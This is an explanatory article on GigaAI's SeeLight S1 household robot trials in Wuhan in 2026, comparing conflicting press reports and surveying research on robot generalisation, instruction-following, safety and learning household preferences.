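# The Wuhan home robot trials: what they still cannot do and what home use would require

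## What is being tested in Wuhan?

On 31 May 2026, the Chinese company GigaAI began trials of a household robot, the SeeLight S1, in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China. The S1 has two arms and a wheeled base, and GigaAI wants it to do housework such as heating food, clearing the table and folding laundry. The home robots on the market today are mostly vacuum cleaners. Machines with arms that can do several different chores remain largely experimental, as Abdullahi noted in *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* (2026), so a plan to put a hundred of them into Wuhan flats drew attention well outside China.

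Much of that attention followed a 7 June article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The article, *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), described two S1 robots serving breakfast and putting away laundry in a Wuhan flat. Its headline cited an expert's view that such robots still have to understand more varied needs and work more efficiently. How much the trials can show about either point depends on what GigaAI is testing and where. The reports disagree on this, and one article gives conflicting accounts.

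### The company and its robot

GigaAI (极佳视界), founded in 2023, specialises in world models, neural networks that predict how a scene will change, such as what a camera will see next if an arm pushes a cup. *3个月狂揽35亿，全球顶配资本集体重仓极佳视界* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the company raised about 3.5 billion yuan in three rounds between March and June 2026. It also reports that the company had an order for about a hundred household robots and a much larger industrial business.

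Zhu Zheng, a co-founder and the chief scientist of GigaAI, runs SeeLight, the company's brand for household robots. (Huang Guan is GigaAI's chief executive, though Abdullahi gives Zhu that title.) China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) names the maker as Hubei Giga World Robot Co, of Wuhan, while other outlets place GigaAI in Beijing. The same executives speak for both, so the Wuhan firm is presumably the local arm. Two Hubei bodies, a humanoid robot innovation centre and an industry alliance, helped develop the S1. The S1 may not be entirely new. In mid-June, Stuff's *chinese robots to be deployed in households* (2026) noted that the company's website listed only the Maker H01, which looks extremely similar.

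*全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026), by a China News Service reporter who visited on 5 June, gives the fullest description of the S1's body. The robot is 1.67 metres tall and takes up less than a square metre of floor. It has clamp-like grippers instead of hands and wheels instead of feet. It can work for eight hours after charging for two. The wheels make it steady and nearly silent on a flat floor, but it cannot use stairs.

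武 says the S1 can do seven chores on its own and names four of them: heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning the table. Shen and Du's account suggests what the full list might be. One robot fetched food, heated chicken wings, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher. The other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe. That makes seven actions, and the Chinese word 武 uses means "subtasks", so the seven chores may be steps in two larger tasks, breakfast and laundry.

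GigaAI's promotional video shows many more chores. China Daily's reporters list bed-making, stir-frying tomatoes and eggs, cleaning a toilet, hanging out washing and feeding fish. Yet on 5 June the project manager, Shang Dengke, told 武 that the team was still teaching the robot to feed goldfish, arrange flowers and tidy toys. A video needs only one good take, so what reporters watched in person is stronger evidence. But their observations don't establish a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot finishes the whole chore to a stated standard, and the reports on the S1 don't give one.

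When the S1 first enters a home, it scans the rooms to build a three-dimensional map and locates the furniture. If the layout changes later, 武 reports, the resident tells the robot to "re-learn the environment", and it updates the map within a few minutes, without an engineer's visit. Ye Yun, GigaAI's vice-president for research and development, went further, telling China Daily that the robot detects rearranged furniture and adjusts in real time. Both accounts could be true if the robot uses the stored map to drive and live cameras to guide its arms, but the resident would still have to tell it when to update the map.

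The two robots learned their chores in under a month of on-site training, according to Shen and Du, who take the figure from the news site chinanews.com. This is unlikely to be all the training they had. 武 reports that heating food alone involves more than ten steps and that each step took a thousand or more practice runs. That makes upwards of ten thousand runs for one chore, or more than 300 a day for a month. Either a large number of robots shared the work, or much of it took place in simulation or before the robots reached the flat. "Under a month" is best read as the time it took to adapt an already trained robot to one particular place. Every new home would need some adaptation of this kind, and a month per home would be far too long for a product.

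### From a spoken command to a movement

The older way to make a robot do a job is to script each movement, such as driving to a set point, lowering the arm to a set height and closing the gripper. The script works as long as everything stays where the engineer found it, which in a factory is most of the time. If someone moves a cup by a hand's width, the gripper misses it. Most robots still follow scripts or rely on a person to steer them remotely, and both methods suit only narrow, repetitive jobs, as Parada wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Google DeepMind.

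The S1 runs on an embodied foundation model, a large neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. GigaAI's executives describe their model only in outline, as a closed loop of perception, understanding and action, but the general design is common. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* page defines the company's own "vision-language-action" model in nearly the same terms, and the company pairs it with a second model for planning.

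Ye gave a handy example to the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in an article by 房, 龙 and colleagues (2026), *市场规模将破110亿美元！频频出圈的人形机器人，为何难以走进家门？*. Someone asks the robot to hand over the glass of water on the table. In a typical system of this type, roughly the following happens:

1. Software turns the speech into text, while the cameras supply pictures of the room.
2. The network matches the words to the pictures: which surface is the table, which object on it is the glass, and where exactly the glass stands in three dimensions.
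3. The network, or a separate planning model, breaks the request into a sequence: drive over, reach, grip, lift, carry, hand over.
4. For the current step the network puts out numbers, which set how the wheels and the joints of the arm should move over the next moment and how far the gripper should close.
5. The motors carry out that short stretch of movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the calculation runs again.

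The repetition in the last step lets the robot respond to changes that a script cannot handle. If somebody nudges the glass, the next picture shows it in its new place and the next set of numbers changes accordingly. Ye told China Daily that the S1 keeps going until the chore is finished, even when people deliberately get in its way. A loop of this sort would make that possible.

The command leaves out much of the information the robot needs. Ye's list includes how hard to hold the glass, how smoothly to move when it is full, and the need to keep the gripper closed until the other person has a firm hold. Nobody writes these details down as rules, so the network has to learn them from examples. *探访湖北人形机器人创新中心* (人民日报海外版, 2026) describes trainers at the Hubei innovation centre recording such examples by steering robots with hand controllers.

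Looser commands leave out even more steps. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, 胡 watched Moz1, a robot from the Chinese company Qianxun, respond to "tidy the living room" (*机器人进家*, 2026). It looked around, put a cola from the table into the fridge, then took a bowl to the dishwasher, though the instruction mentioned none of this. Qianxun's staff told 胡 that the housework was a demonstration and that the company was not yet considering homes. GigaAI has much the same kind of technology but has announced that it is going into homes, which makes its trials worth following.

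Even a robot that doesn't follow a script may only handle a narrow range of situations. A neural network that has practised on one fridge may fail on a fridge with a different handle, and the resident would hardly care whether the failure came from a script or a network. A home robot needs to generalise, which means succeeding with homes, objects or tasks that were not in its training data. Zhu said this separates household robots from the humanoids that dance on stage. Dancing and flips depend mainly on control of the body, which engineers can largely train in virtual environments, while housework requires much stronger generalisation. Ye said that nothing in a home is fixed, including the surroundings, the tasks and the family's habits. Chen Yingying, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told 房 and colleagues that weak generalisation is the biggest technical obstacle to robots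 in the home.

In 人民日报海外版's *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics centre at a Shenzhen research institute, argued that nobody can train a separate system for every household. Liu judges a robot more by how quickly it adapts to a new task than by how many skills it has. On that view, whether the S1 can do chores in an unfamiliar place matters more than how many it can do.

### Where the robots are

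Reporters watched the S1 in a furnished model flat of about 150 square metres in Guanggu (Optics Valley), Wuhan's high-tech district. The robots made breakfast there in just under eight minutes, which is fair evidence that the hardware and software work together. If the on-site training took place in the same flat, the breakfast shows that the robots could repeat a task in the kitchen where they had practised it, but it is almost no evidence that they can generalise.

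The community test is the first phase of the trials proper. According to 房 and colleagues, it began on 31 May in Guanggu Zhiyu, an apartment complex for skilled workers in the same district. The model flat may be in that complex too, but the reports are unclear. Flats in one complex tend to share layouts and fittings, so coping with many of them is a harder test for robots than the model flat, but still a mild one. 房 and colleagues similarly say there is a long way to go from a few chores in one community to thousands of different homes.

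The announced second phase is a household trial that would put free robots in 100 ordinary homes in Wuhan, including homes with elderly people, children or pets. It would seriously test how well the robots generalise. GigaAI intends to choose households with a range of family structures. By early June, its WeChat account had received more than 2,000 messages from people eager to sign up.

English-language coverage has run these settings together. The main reports compare as follows.

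| Report | Date (2026) | The first 100 robots | Robots in ordinary homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullahi | 25 May | Employee housing, from late May | First half of 2027 |
| 武 | 7 June | Already in a residential community | 100 free places, third quarter of 2026 |
| Shen and Du | 7 June | Already in "household testing" | Third quarter of 2026 |
| China Daily | 8 June | No mention | 100 robots, from the third quarter of 2026 |
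| 房 and colleagues | 2 July | Guanggu Zhiyu from 31 May, no number given | In batches, from the third quarter of 2026 |

Most of the confusion comes from the number 100, which is both the number of robots in the first batch, for the community test, and the number of places in the household trial. 武 wrote that the first hundred robots had moved into a *community*. Shen and Du's article called this "household testing", although it ends with Zhu explaining that real households would join in the third quarter. eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* (2026), published the same day, went further in its headline, but its text describes the robots working in model homes.

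The evidence favours the more modest reading, that in June the robots were in the model flat and the apartment complex but not yet in ordinary households. Zhu's own words and China Daily's account both support this. The report of 2 July is the most convincing, because 房 and colleagues wrote it when the community test was a month old and still described the move into residents' homes as a future step. They say the test took place in "real household scenarios", but that phrase could include a furnished flat with nobody living in it. It is unclear whether any tenants of Guanggu Zhiyu shared their flats with an S1, or how many robots actually worked there. The announced figure is a hundred, while the accounts from the model flat describe two.

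The 2027 date comes from Changjiang Daily, a Wuhan newspaper, according to tech360.tv. The newspaper reported on 21 May that Zhu expected free household testing "as early as the first half of 2027". About two weeks later, Zhu gave the third quarter of 2026 instead. The later statement replaces the earlier one, although the reports do not explain the change.

### The S2, and the news since the summer

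GigaAI also promised a successor, the SeeLight S2, for the third quarter. Zhu told Shen and Du that it would have a smaller base, longer battery life, a wider range for the arms and better algorithms. 武 describes an unnamed machine, which must be the S2, with a base 60% smaller in volume, 70% more battery life and 40% more reach, enough to fetch things or wipe windows up to a height of 2.2 metres.

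If the battery figure is accurate, it means about thirteen and a half hours on one charge, close to a full waking day. A base that loses 60% of its volume evenly in all directions becomes only about a quarter narrower, or a little over a third narrower if it keeps its height. That could still decide whether the robot fits through a narrow passage or into a small bathroom. The team gives tight corridors and small flats as the reason for the change, which implies that the S1 is too bulky for some of the homes it is meant for.

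The S2 and the household trial are due in the same quarter, so it is unclear which robot the families would get. 房 and colleagues name the S1. If GigaAI sends the S2 instead, only part of what it learned about the S1 in the apartment complex will apply to the S2.

The third quarter ended on 30 September, and as of early December 2026 there is no public report that the S2 has come out, that the household trial has begun, or that GigaAI has published results from either phase. The latest report on the S1 is 今日热点网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), company publicity from 25 August about a partnership with the furniture-mall chain Red Star Macalline. It places the S1 in Guanggu Zhiyu and mentions no other homes. The new work it announces is greeting and guiding visitors and patrolling the malls, none of which is housework.

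With five weeks left in the quarter in which families were to receive their robots, the lack of news in the company's own publicity is more significant than a lack of press coverage, since newspapers lose interest in robots quickly. A delay is the most likely explanation, though the trial may have started quietly with a few households. If it opens in the first half of 2027, the date that seemed outdated in June will have been correct.

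## What did the expert say, and about which robots?

The only outside expert in the Global Times article is Li Yonglu, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He must be the "expert" in Shen and Du's headline, but in the text he doesn't mention efficiency, the variety of people's needs, GigaAI or the S1. The headline seems to combine Li's general remarks about robots with a phrase from the manufacturer and timings from other people's reports.

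### Who said what

Zhu, the head of the SeeLight brand, spoke directly to Global Times on the day the article came out. Li probably didn't speak to the paper himself. The article credits his first remark to Vista, a Chinese magazine, and gives no source for the rest, which presumably also come from Vista. The main claims are grouped by speaker below.

| Claim | Speaker | Which robots |
|---|---|---|
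| The robot made breakfast in under eight minutes | chinanews.com | S1 |
| The robot plans its own steps and keeps learning in use | Zhu, to Global Times | S1 |
| Grasping and folding can be harder for robots than Go or mathematics | Li, in Vista | Robots in general |
| Many simple-looking chores are among the hardest for robots to take over | Li, probably in Vista | Household robots in general |
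| Robots still struggle with judgement, understanding and reasoning | Li, probably in Vista | Robots in general |
| Tidying four books can take more than five minutes | Users, through unnamed media reports | Not stated |
| An upgraded model will meet diverse household needs | Zhu, to Global Times | S2 |

The word "understand" in the headline probably comes from Li's remark about judgement and reasoning. The closest match for "various needs" is Zhu's description of the S2, and his example is fetching things from high places. A robot with a longer reach could do that without understanding its owners any better. The only match for efficiency is the passage of timings, which has no named speaker.

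The body of the article also makes Li seem closer to the Wuhan trials than he was. Shen and Du go straight from Zhu's account of messy, unpredictable households to Li, who "said that the challenge reflects" a well-known paradox in AI, so he seems to be answering Zhu. They call the robots that GigaAI is putting into homes "still-developing", and use the same phrase two paragraphs later when they paraphrase Li. But they give no title or date for the Vista article, so it is unclear what question Li was answering. He may not have heard of the S1, which GigaAI had unveiled only 18 days earlier.

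The headline gives the impression that someone independent of GigaAI assessed the S1, but nobody in the article does. An editor could have written it without meaning to mislead anyone, just by trying to fit a long article into one line. The two gaps it names may still be real.

### The books, the garment and the mug

The article cites "some media reports" that people who tried robots' housekeeping services found that tidying four books could take more than five minutes and folding one piece of clothing often took over ten. The robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug. Shen and Du add that it moved so slowly that it almost seemed to be dawdling on purpose.

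These people were probably not trying the S1, because in early June the household trial had not begun and GigaAI offered no housekeeping service to the public. Another Chinese company, X Square Robot (自变量), did offer one, sending robots out with human cleaners on paid home visits. Its chief executive, Wang Qian, had told 赵 (2026), in *对话自变量CEO王潜*, that from May anyone would be able to order a visit through an app.

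Complaints about that service resemble those in Global Times. The day before Shen and Du's article appeared, 梁 (2026), in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*, warned that such a robot might stop halfway through wiping a table to "think", or put slippers in the kitchen. 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026) describes a robot that often thought for several minutes over a simple action while tidying a desk, and could not find the shoe cabinet. Jobs that took the cleaner a minute could take the robot half an hour. In August, 温 (2026), in *机器人进家庭*, asked Gan Ruyi, who leads X Square's work on algorithms, about the complaints of slowness and noise. Gan accepted that the technology could still improve and added that real users don't live by a script.

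The chores also fit X Square's service, since tidying a desk could easily include putting away four books, and 温 saw the company's robots folding clothes at a robot conference. The service is therefore the most likely origin of at least some of the timings, but this isn't certain. The half hour in 金角财经 doesn't match any figure in Global Times, and that article came out eight days too late to be the source. The original report of the books, the garment and the mug remains untraced, and Shen and Du's plural "services" could refer to more than one company.

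Even with a confirmed source, the figures would be hard to use. Global Times doesn't report the number of attempts, whether anyone had to step in, or whether the ten minutes for a garment include failed folds. Without that information, nobody can work out a success rate or throughput (chores finished successfully per hour). It would also be a mistake to apply the figures to the S1, because a robot that needs over a minute to put away a book would have trouble matching the S1's breakfast time, even in a familiar kitchen.

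They are also a poor guide to home robots in general. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that in autumn 2026 Memo, a robot from the American company Sunday, folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions, or about 15 per session, in 20 homes it had never been in before. At ten minutes per garment, the average session would have lasted more than two and a half hours, so Memo was probably much faster than that.

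Li said that the arrival of half-finished household robots had made people reassess the value of domestic labour, because so many chores that look simple are hard to hand over to a machine. X Square's visits do support this. A three-hour visit costs 149 yuan, which 梁 explains is the price of a full clean by a person. The robot does what it can, with an engineer standing by.

### Moravec's paradox

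The paradox Li referred to is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. At a conference in December 2025, the investor Stephanie Zhan summarised the paradox as "what looks easy is really hard" (Gordon, 2025, *专家称机器人仍难完成简单的人类动作*). Li's examples were Go and mathematics for the easy tasks, and grasping objects and folding clothes for the hard ones.

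Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving animals' ability to see, move and handle things for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning is much newer, perhaps less than 100,000 years old by Moravec's estimate. It feels harder to people because they are so good at the older skills that they don't notice using them. How hard a task feels is therefore a bad measure of how much computation it takes. An engineer who tries to copy both kinds of skill finds reasoning easier to match, because evolution has had little time to refine it.

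Clearing a table takes this hidden skill. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg points out that a person can do it with one eye shut, but a robot with two cameras still struggles to work out exactly where everything is. The S1's map of the rooms doesn't solve this problem, because the robot needs a far more precise position for a cup it has to grip than for a wall it has to avoid.

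Then there is the movement itself. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, spoke at the same conference as Zhan and said that someone picking up a bottle uses vision to "continuously correct" the action. Pathak showed a video of a Skild robot skipping along a pavement and remarked that it was interacting with nothing except the ground. Zhu drew much the same line between robots that dance and robots that do housework. (Both men sell robots or the software for them, but here they were pointing out how hard their own problem is.)

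The paradox is an observation, not a law. Nobody drew up a list of all human tasks and checked which ones were hard for computers. Early AI researchers chose draughts, chess and logical proofs partly because these have tidy rules and a clear result, which also makes them convenient for a computer. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines get little attention, as do tasks that are too hard for both, so the striking contrasts that remain can look like a rule. Face recognition is one exception. It is effortless for people, and evolution has had plenty of time to perfect it, yet computers now do it well.

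Computers learned to recognise faces from enormous numbers of labelled photographs, which suggests instead that machines are good at whatever they have data for. Li holds a similar view. In an interview with 邱 (2026), in *上交系物理AI公司获蚂蚁、元璟领投数亿元，数据综合成本低于行业30%*, he said that language models could draw on an internet that already existed, while robotics has nothing like it. He compared the work to making a cake by first sowing the seeds, when others can buy the cream and the sponge.

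The two explanations are compatible. Evolution would explain why people are so good at handling things, and the lack of data would explain why robots are so bad at it. If the main obstacle is data, the gap should narrow as companies record more housework, and the paradox could stop holding fairly soon. Moravec's reasoning gives no basis for predicting when that would happen.

Moravec's paradox partly explains poor efficiency, one of the two gaps in the headline, because grasping and folding are exactly the skills Moravec thought would be hard for robots. But a robot could do a hard task quickly and clumsily, so the paradox can't account for ten minutes a garment without some further reason why robots hesitate.

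Moravec's paradox is much less help in explaining why robots struggle to understand people's needs. Working out what a family wants takes judgement and reasoning, which on Moravec's account should be the easier part for a machine. Li seems to treat this as a separate problem, since he lists judgement, understanding and reasoning as difficulties beyond movement and manipulation. The paradox can't support his claim that these are difficult for robots, and Shen and Du don't report what evidence he has for it.

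### Li's research and his company

Li is well placed to comment on robots in general. 邱 credits Li's team with more than 60 research papers over nearly ten years, mostly on how computers can perceive people, understand their actions and learn from them. The team's best-known software, AlphaPose, finds the position of a person's body in a picture. Another of its systems, HAJL, uses AI to help people demonstrate tasks to a robot, so the demonstrations take less effort to collect.

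Li's team and Ant Lingbo, the robotics company of the Chinese payments group Ant, also helped create GM-100, a benchmark that measures whether an embodied foundation model still works when it controls a robot with a different body. A GM-100 score for GigaAI's model would be useful because the S2 is to have different proportions, but the reports on the S1 don't include one. Even a good score would not show how the robot copes with an unfamiliar kitchen.

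He also founded a start-up, RhOS, whose name stands for robot, human, object and scene. On 30 November 2026, 邱 reported that it had recently raised several hundred million yuan in two rounds, with Ant Group leading the second. RhOS is building a model with what Li calls physical intuition, a rough sense, without deliberate reasoning, of how an object will behave. It also sells robot makers training data, testing and help with model training.

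In one experiment, Li's team tested for generalisation by training its model, IPR-1, on 1,000 computer games. The team then froze the network, so that it could learn nothing more, and tried it on 200 games it had never seen, without instructions or human examples. Li says it did better than several other kinds of model. The design is strict, and home robots should be tested the same way, with no further training and in kitchens that are new to them. However, a kitchen leaves far less room for error than a game, and success in games is weak evidence of success in kitchens.

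By November Li's emphasis had changed. Shen and Du report that he stressed robots' weakness at understanding and reasoning. But he told 邱 that general models such as GPT-6 were giving robots a stronger grasp of meaning and better planning, and that he wanted to build a fast layer underneath. Balancing or playing table tennis may take tens or hundreds of decisions a second, he said, while today's large models manage a few at most. A robot pouring water has to decide whether to tilt the jug by 15 degrees or 20 while the water is flowing.

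Both statements can be right, because a robot's planning can improve a lot and still be poor. But the later one describes a need for the product RhOS is developing, and Li's opinion that the industry has too little useful data suits the company's other business. He is therefore an interested party as well as an academic. That doesn't make him wrong, and he said most of this openly while talking about his own company. Global Times gave only his university post, and it is unclear whether RhOS already existed when Li spoke to Vista.

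Li told 邱 that robotics might really take off once models could reach a pass mark in hundreds or thousands of different settings, because robots at work would then collect the data to improve themselves. Global Times didn't have this remark, but it is his most useful one for judging the Wuhan trials, since in June the S1 had shown reporters what it could do in just one flat. Li hoped the industry would reach a steadier stage in late 2027 or early 2028.

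## What must a robot understand to meet a household's needs?

According to the Global Times headline, home robots must better understand varied needs, but nobody in the article explained what this would involve. Suppose someone tells a robot to clear the table, which holds a half-full glass, a child's toy and someone's medicine. The robot has to work out which table is meant and find the three objects. It also has to realise that the glass can spill, work out whose medicine it is and whether that person wants it moved, and notice when it doesn't know enough and should ask. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, and a robot can be good at one and poor at another.

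房 and colleagues point out that a table with a cup on it today may have fruit, toys or medicine on it tomorrow. Clearing it involves all three things that Ye said are never fixed in a home. The surroundings change because the objects do. The task changes because "clear the table" may mean washing up one day and making room for homework the next. And every family has its own habits about where medicine goes.

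### What people want from a robot

China Daily describes three of the messages that people sent to GigaAI about the free trial. A working woman, exhausted from looking after two children and elderly parents, wanted more time with her children. A couple, both aged 75 and living without help, struggled with cooking and cleaning. They hoped a robot would do the chores, remind them to take their medicine and chat with them. A woman whose two dogs and two cats constantly leave her home in a mess wondered whether robots could really make life easier.

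Several of these wishes aren't chores. A reminder to take medicine needs no arms, but the robot would need information about the prescription and, ideally, about whether the person has already taken the dose. A robot for chatting is a different product from one that folds laundry. The working mother wants time, and a robot that needs her to stand beside it won't save her any, even if it can do twenty chores. The pet owner does want cleaning, but the mess comes back within the hour and a pet may be asleep on the laundry.

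The people who wrote in are not typical of Wuhan, because they had heard about the trial, use WeChat and asked for a robot. They don't include anyone who would refuse to have one in the house, or most of the old people who don't use a smartphone, some of whom may need help more than the couple who wrote. China Daily also picked the three messages, presumably because they made good examples.

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,000 simulated everyday activities for testing robots, is based on a much larger survey. It asked 1,461 people in the United States to rate activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and gave 50 ratings for each of 2,090 activities. They rated tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor highest and games lowest.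 The average rating was 5.16, slightly below the middle of the scale, so people did not want a robot to do everything. In pilot tests, replacing "robot" with "assistant" or "automation" made no significant difference.

The survey is limited evidence of the couple's other wishes, because Li and colleagues first removed activities that their simulator couldn't handle, including any that involved other people or live animals. Respondents therefore had no chance to rate tasks such as reminding a grandparent about tablets. Only about 6% of respondents reported a disability, and people of working age, especially those between 30 and 40, outnumbered the retired. Li and colleagues acknowledge that disabled and elderly people might benefit most and suggest surveying them separately.

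Both sources suggest that people want help with cleaning, and the S1's breakfast and laundry routines are reasonable places to start. Neither source gives a good estimate of how many people want company, reminders or help with a relative. The working mother is the most likely of the three applicants to have a glass, a toy and medicine on the same table.

### Does the robot use the words?

Ye told China Daily that the S1 can understand and carry out commands in everyday speech. A robot that clears the table when asked doesn't prove this, because it may be responding only to the sight of dirty dishes and would then have done the same whatever anyone said. Several research groups have checked for this problem in vision-language-action models, the general type of network the S1 uses.

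*LangForce* (2026) compared a model trained and tested with the usual instructions to one trained and tested with only the pictures. Across 24 simulated household tasks, the model with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time and the model without them 44.6%. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the picture alone was usually enough to identify the task.

Other researchers changed the instruction instead of the scene. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket still did so when researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless letters. When they removed the dressing, the model still made the movements and closed the gripper on air. In a more realistic test reported in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the instruction named a different object in the same scene, but the models still went for the original one in nearly all the runs.

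These were simulations, but *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found the same fault in experiments that included real robots. When told to take a different object that was in plain view, every model in the study mostly picked up the old one. Probes, which are simple statistical tools that read information out of a network's internal numbers, could accurately recover which object the instruction had named, but the words had little influence on where the arm went. This suggests that better language understanding won't fix the problem by itself. The training probably has to include many scenes in which the same objects call for different actions, so that the model can't succeed without using the instruction.

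If the working mother says "clear the table but leave the toy", the robot might take the toy anyway. A demonstration in which the robot successfully clears the whole table on request would not reveal this weakness. Testers could easily check for it by setting the same table twice and asking for only the glass the first time and only the toy the second. Reporters in the Wuhan model flat saw set routines, so it is unclear whether the S1 has this problem.

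Robots also have difficulty with instructions about *how* to do something, such as where to hold an object or which way round to carry it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes these from instructions about what to do. In training, the instruction normally describes only the task and stays the same throughout, while the robot's movements keep changing. The study's hypothesis is that a model therefore learns to treat the instruction as a label for the task. It may follow "clear the table" but fail to follow "hold the glass lower down".

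A separate planning model, like the one Google DeepMind uses, should help with complicated requests. It could turn "clear the table but leave the toy" into a list of steps that doesn't include the toy. But each step still goes to a network that moves the arms, and if that network relies more on the image than on the words, it can fail to follow the planner's instructions just as it can fail to follow a person's.

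### Finding the table and what is on it

A robot only needs to know roughly where a table is to go to it. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, built a system that lets a four-legged Spot robot remember where it last saw people's belongings. They counted a test run as a success if the robot stopped within a metre of the object. That is accurate enough for reaching a table, but far too rough for picking up a glass.

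The speaker may also not name the object she means. For example, someone with full hands might say "take that" and nod at something behind the robot. In *Take That for Me* (2025), the robot first tries to work out what "that" refers to and, if it can't, asks the speaker.

Once the robot has picked up the toy, it has to work out where the toy belongs, and general knowledge about homes is not always enough. Mugs are usually near the kitchen, but one resident may keep a favourite on the desk. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues that knowing a resident's habits helps a robot find some kinds of object but not others. Its method therefore sets, for each object, how much weight to give the resident's habits relative to those of people in general.

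### What nobody mentions

Chen gave 房 and colleagues the example of a half-full glass at the edge of a table. She said that as well as recognising the glass, the robot should infer that it is fragile, contains liquid and could tip over with a slight knock. The robot should adjust its movement to each of these facts. For example, it should approach the glass from the side so that a small error doesn't push it off the table. To decide where to put the medicine, the robot needs to consider the objects around it as well as the packet itself. The toy on the same table means there is probably a child in the home, so the robot should avoid a low shelf.

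Engineers can build some of this understanding into a robot. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that an empty cup and a cup of water need different movements near electronics. It also describes physical experiments in which a safety filter restricted a robot arm differently when it carried a dry sponge than when it carried a cup of water. But a robot can identify a danger and still cause an accident. It also has to predict what its movement will do, use that prediction to set a limit on the movement and keep to the limit.

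The usual way of scoring robots hides such failures. In an example from *SafeCasa* (2026), a robot drops an object, but the attempt counts as a success because the object happens to land in the target area. In most of the 32 simulated test cases in *OopsieVerse* (2026), the robot can reach the goal in an easy way that risks breaking something or a safer way that takes more care. The hazards in *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) include a wine bottle or vase on the edge of a cabinet that could fall on a baby or a kitten. The quickest way to clear the mother's table is to sweep everything into a bin, and a robot that did this would pass a test that checks only whether the table is empty.

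Researchers disagree about how robots will come to understand such things. Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told 房 and colleagues that foundation models built mainly around language are not an efficient way to represent space, physical causes and movement. Ye's answer is to train on much more than language, including internet video, recordings of people, simulations and real robots. Wu Yiming, who founded a robotics company in Xi'an, thinks that data alone will never be enough and that the field needs a theoretical breakthrough. (His company sells a system based on a mathematical description of space, so he isn't neutral, and neither is Ye.)

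Wu Yiming proposes that a robot that really understands cups should be able to recognise a new one without having seen ten thousand others, and then tell your cup from mine. This is a good test of a home robot, but it combines two problems. The robot needs to know about cups to recognise an unfamiliar one, and about the family to know whose it is. No understanding of space or matter would let it work out which of two identical cups belongs to the grandmother, so it has to watch or be told.

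### Whose cup, and whose habits?

It would be tedious for people to specify a place for everything they own. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) instead ask the user for a few written examples, such as that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A large language model summarises these as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The robot then applies the rule to things the user never mentioned, so it puts a beige shirt in the drawer.

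The method chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects in 96 written scenarios. A real robot tidying a floor put away 85.0% of objects correctly. It was good with broad categories such as toys and clothes, but Schwarz (2023) reports in *Engineers clean up with TidyBot* that it had more trouble telling metal from plastic, or shirts from other clothes.

TidyBot's 91.2% doesn't carry over to messier preferences. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) compared several methods on PARSEC, a benchmark with 72 users and 15 pieces of furniture. A variant of TidyBot got only 44% of placements right. The comparison is a little unfair because the variant learned from one past arrangement picked at random, while other methods could use all five. But TidyBot's own scenarios were also easy in one respect, with two to five places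 to put things and two examples for each place.

Collin and Ayub's system, APOLLO, reached 61% on PARSEC. For each user and home, it trains a small model from scratch that runs on an ordinary processor. The model assigns a probability to each place an object could go. If the top two are nearly tied, APOLLO passes the decision to a large language model, which happened for about 23% of objects. APOLLO scored only two percentage points higher than using the language model for every object, so the main gain was in speed and cost.

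Their other experiment is closer to the mother's problem, because it includes objects that the robot shouldn't put anywhere. In simulated rooms with several pieces of furniture, APOLLO's accuracy fell to 39%. The language model on its own correctly left objects unplaced only 22% of the time. The small model did so 56% of the time, but was much worse at choosing where the other objects should go. The language model dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The bigger weakness is that another language model invented the users and their preferences, which Collin and Ayub say is no substitute for real people.

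A home robot needs to leave some things where they are. Collin and Ayub note that some people keep objects in view because they would otherwise forget them. A 75-year-old may leave medicine on the table as a reminder, which a robot told to tidy up would remove by putting the medicine in a cabinet. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) sorts people's reasons for placing objects into four kinds: practicality, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense. Common sense would put the medicine in the cabinet, but the robot needs to know that this person habitually keeps it on the table and that habit takes priority here.

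Some robots learn such preferences by watching, and others learn them from feedback. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier system that predicted how to handle a new chore from a person's past decisions about delegating chores, using general concepts such as "fragile objects". If the owner always prefers to carry glasses herself, such a system could stop the robot from touching the glass.

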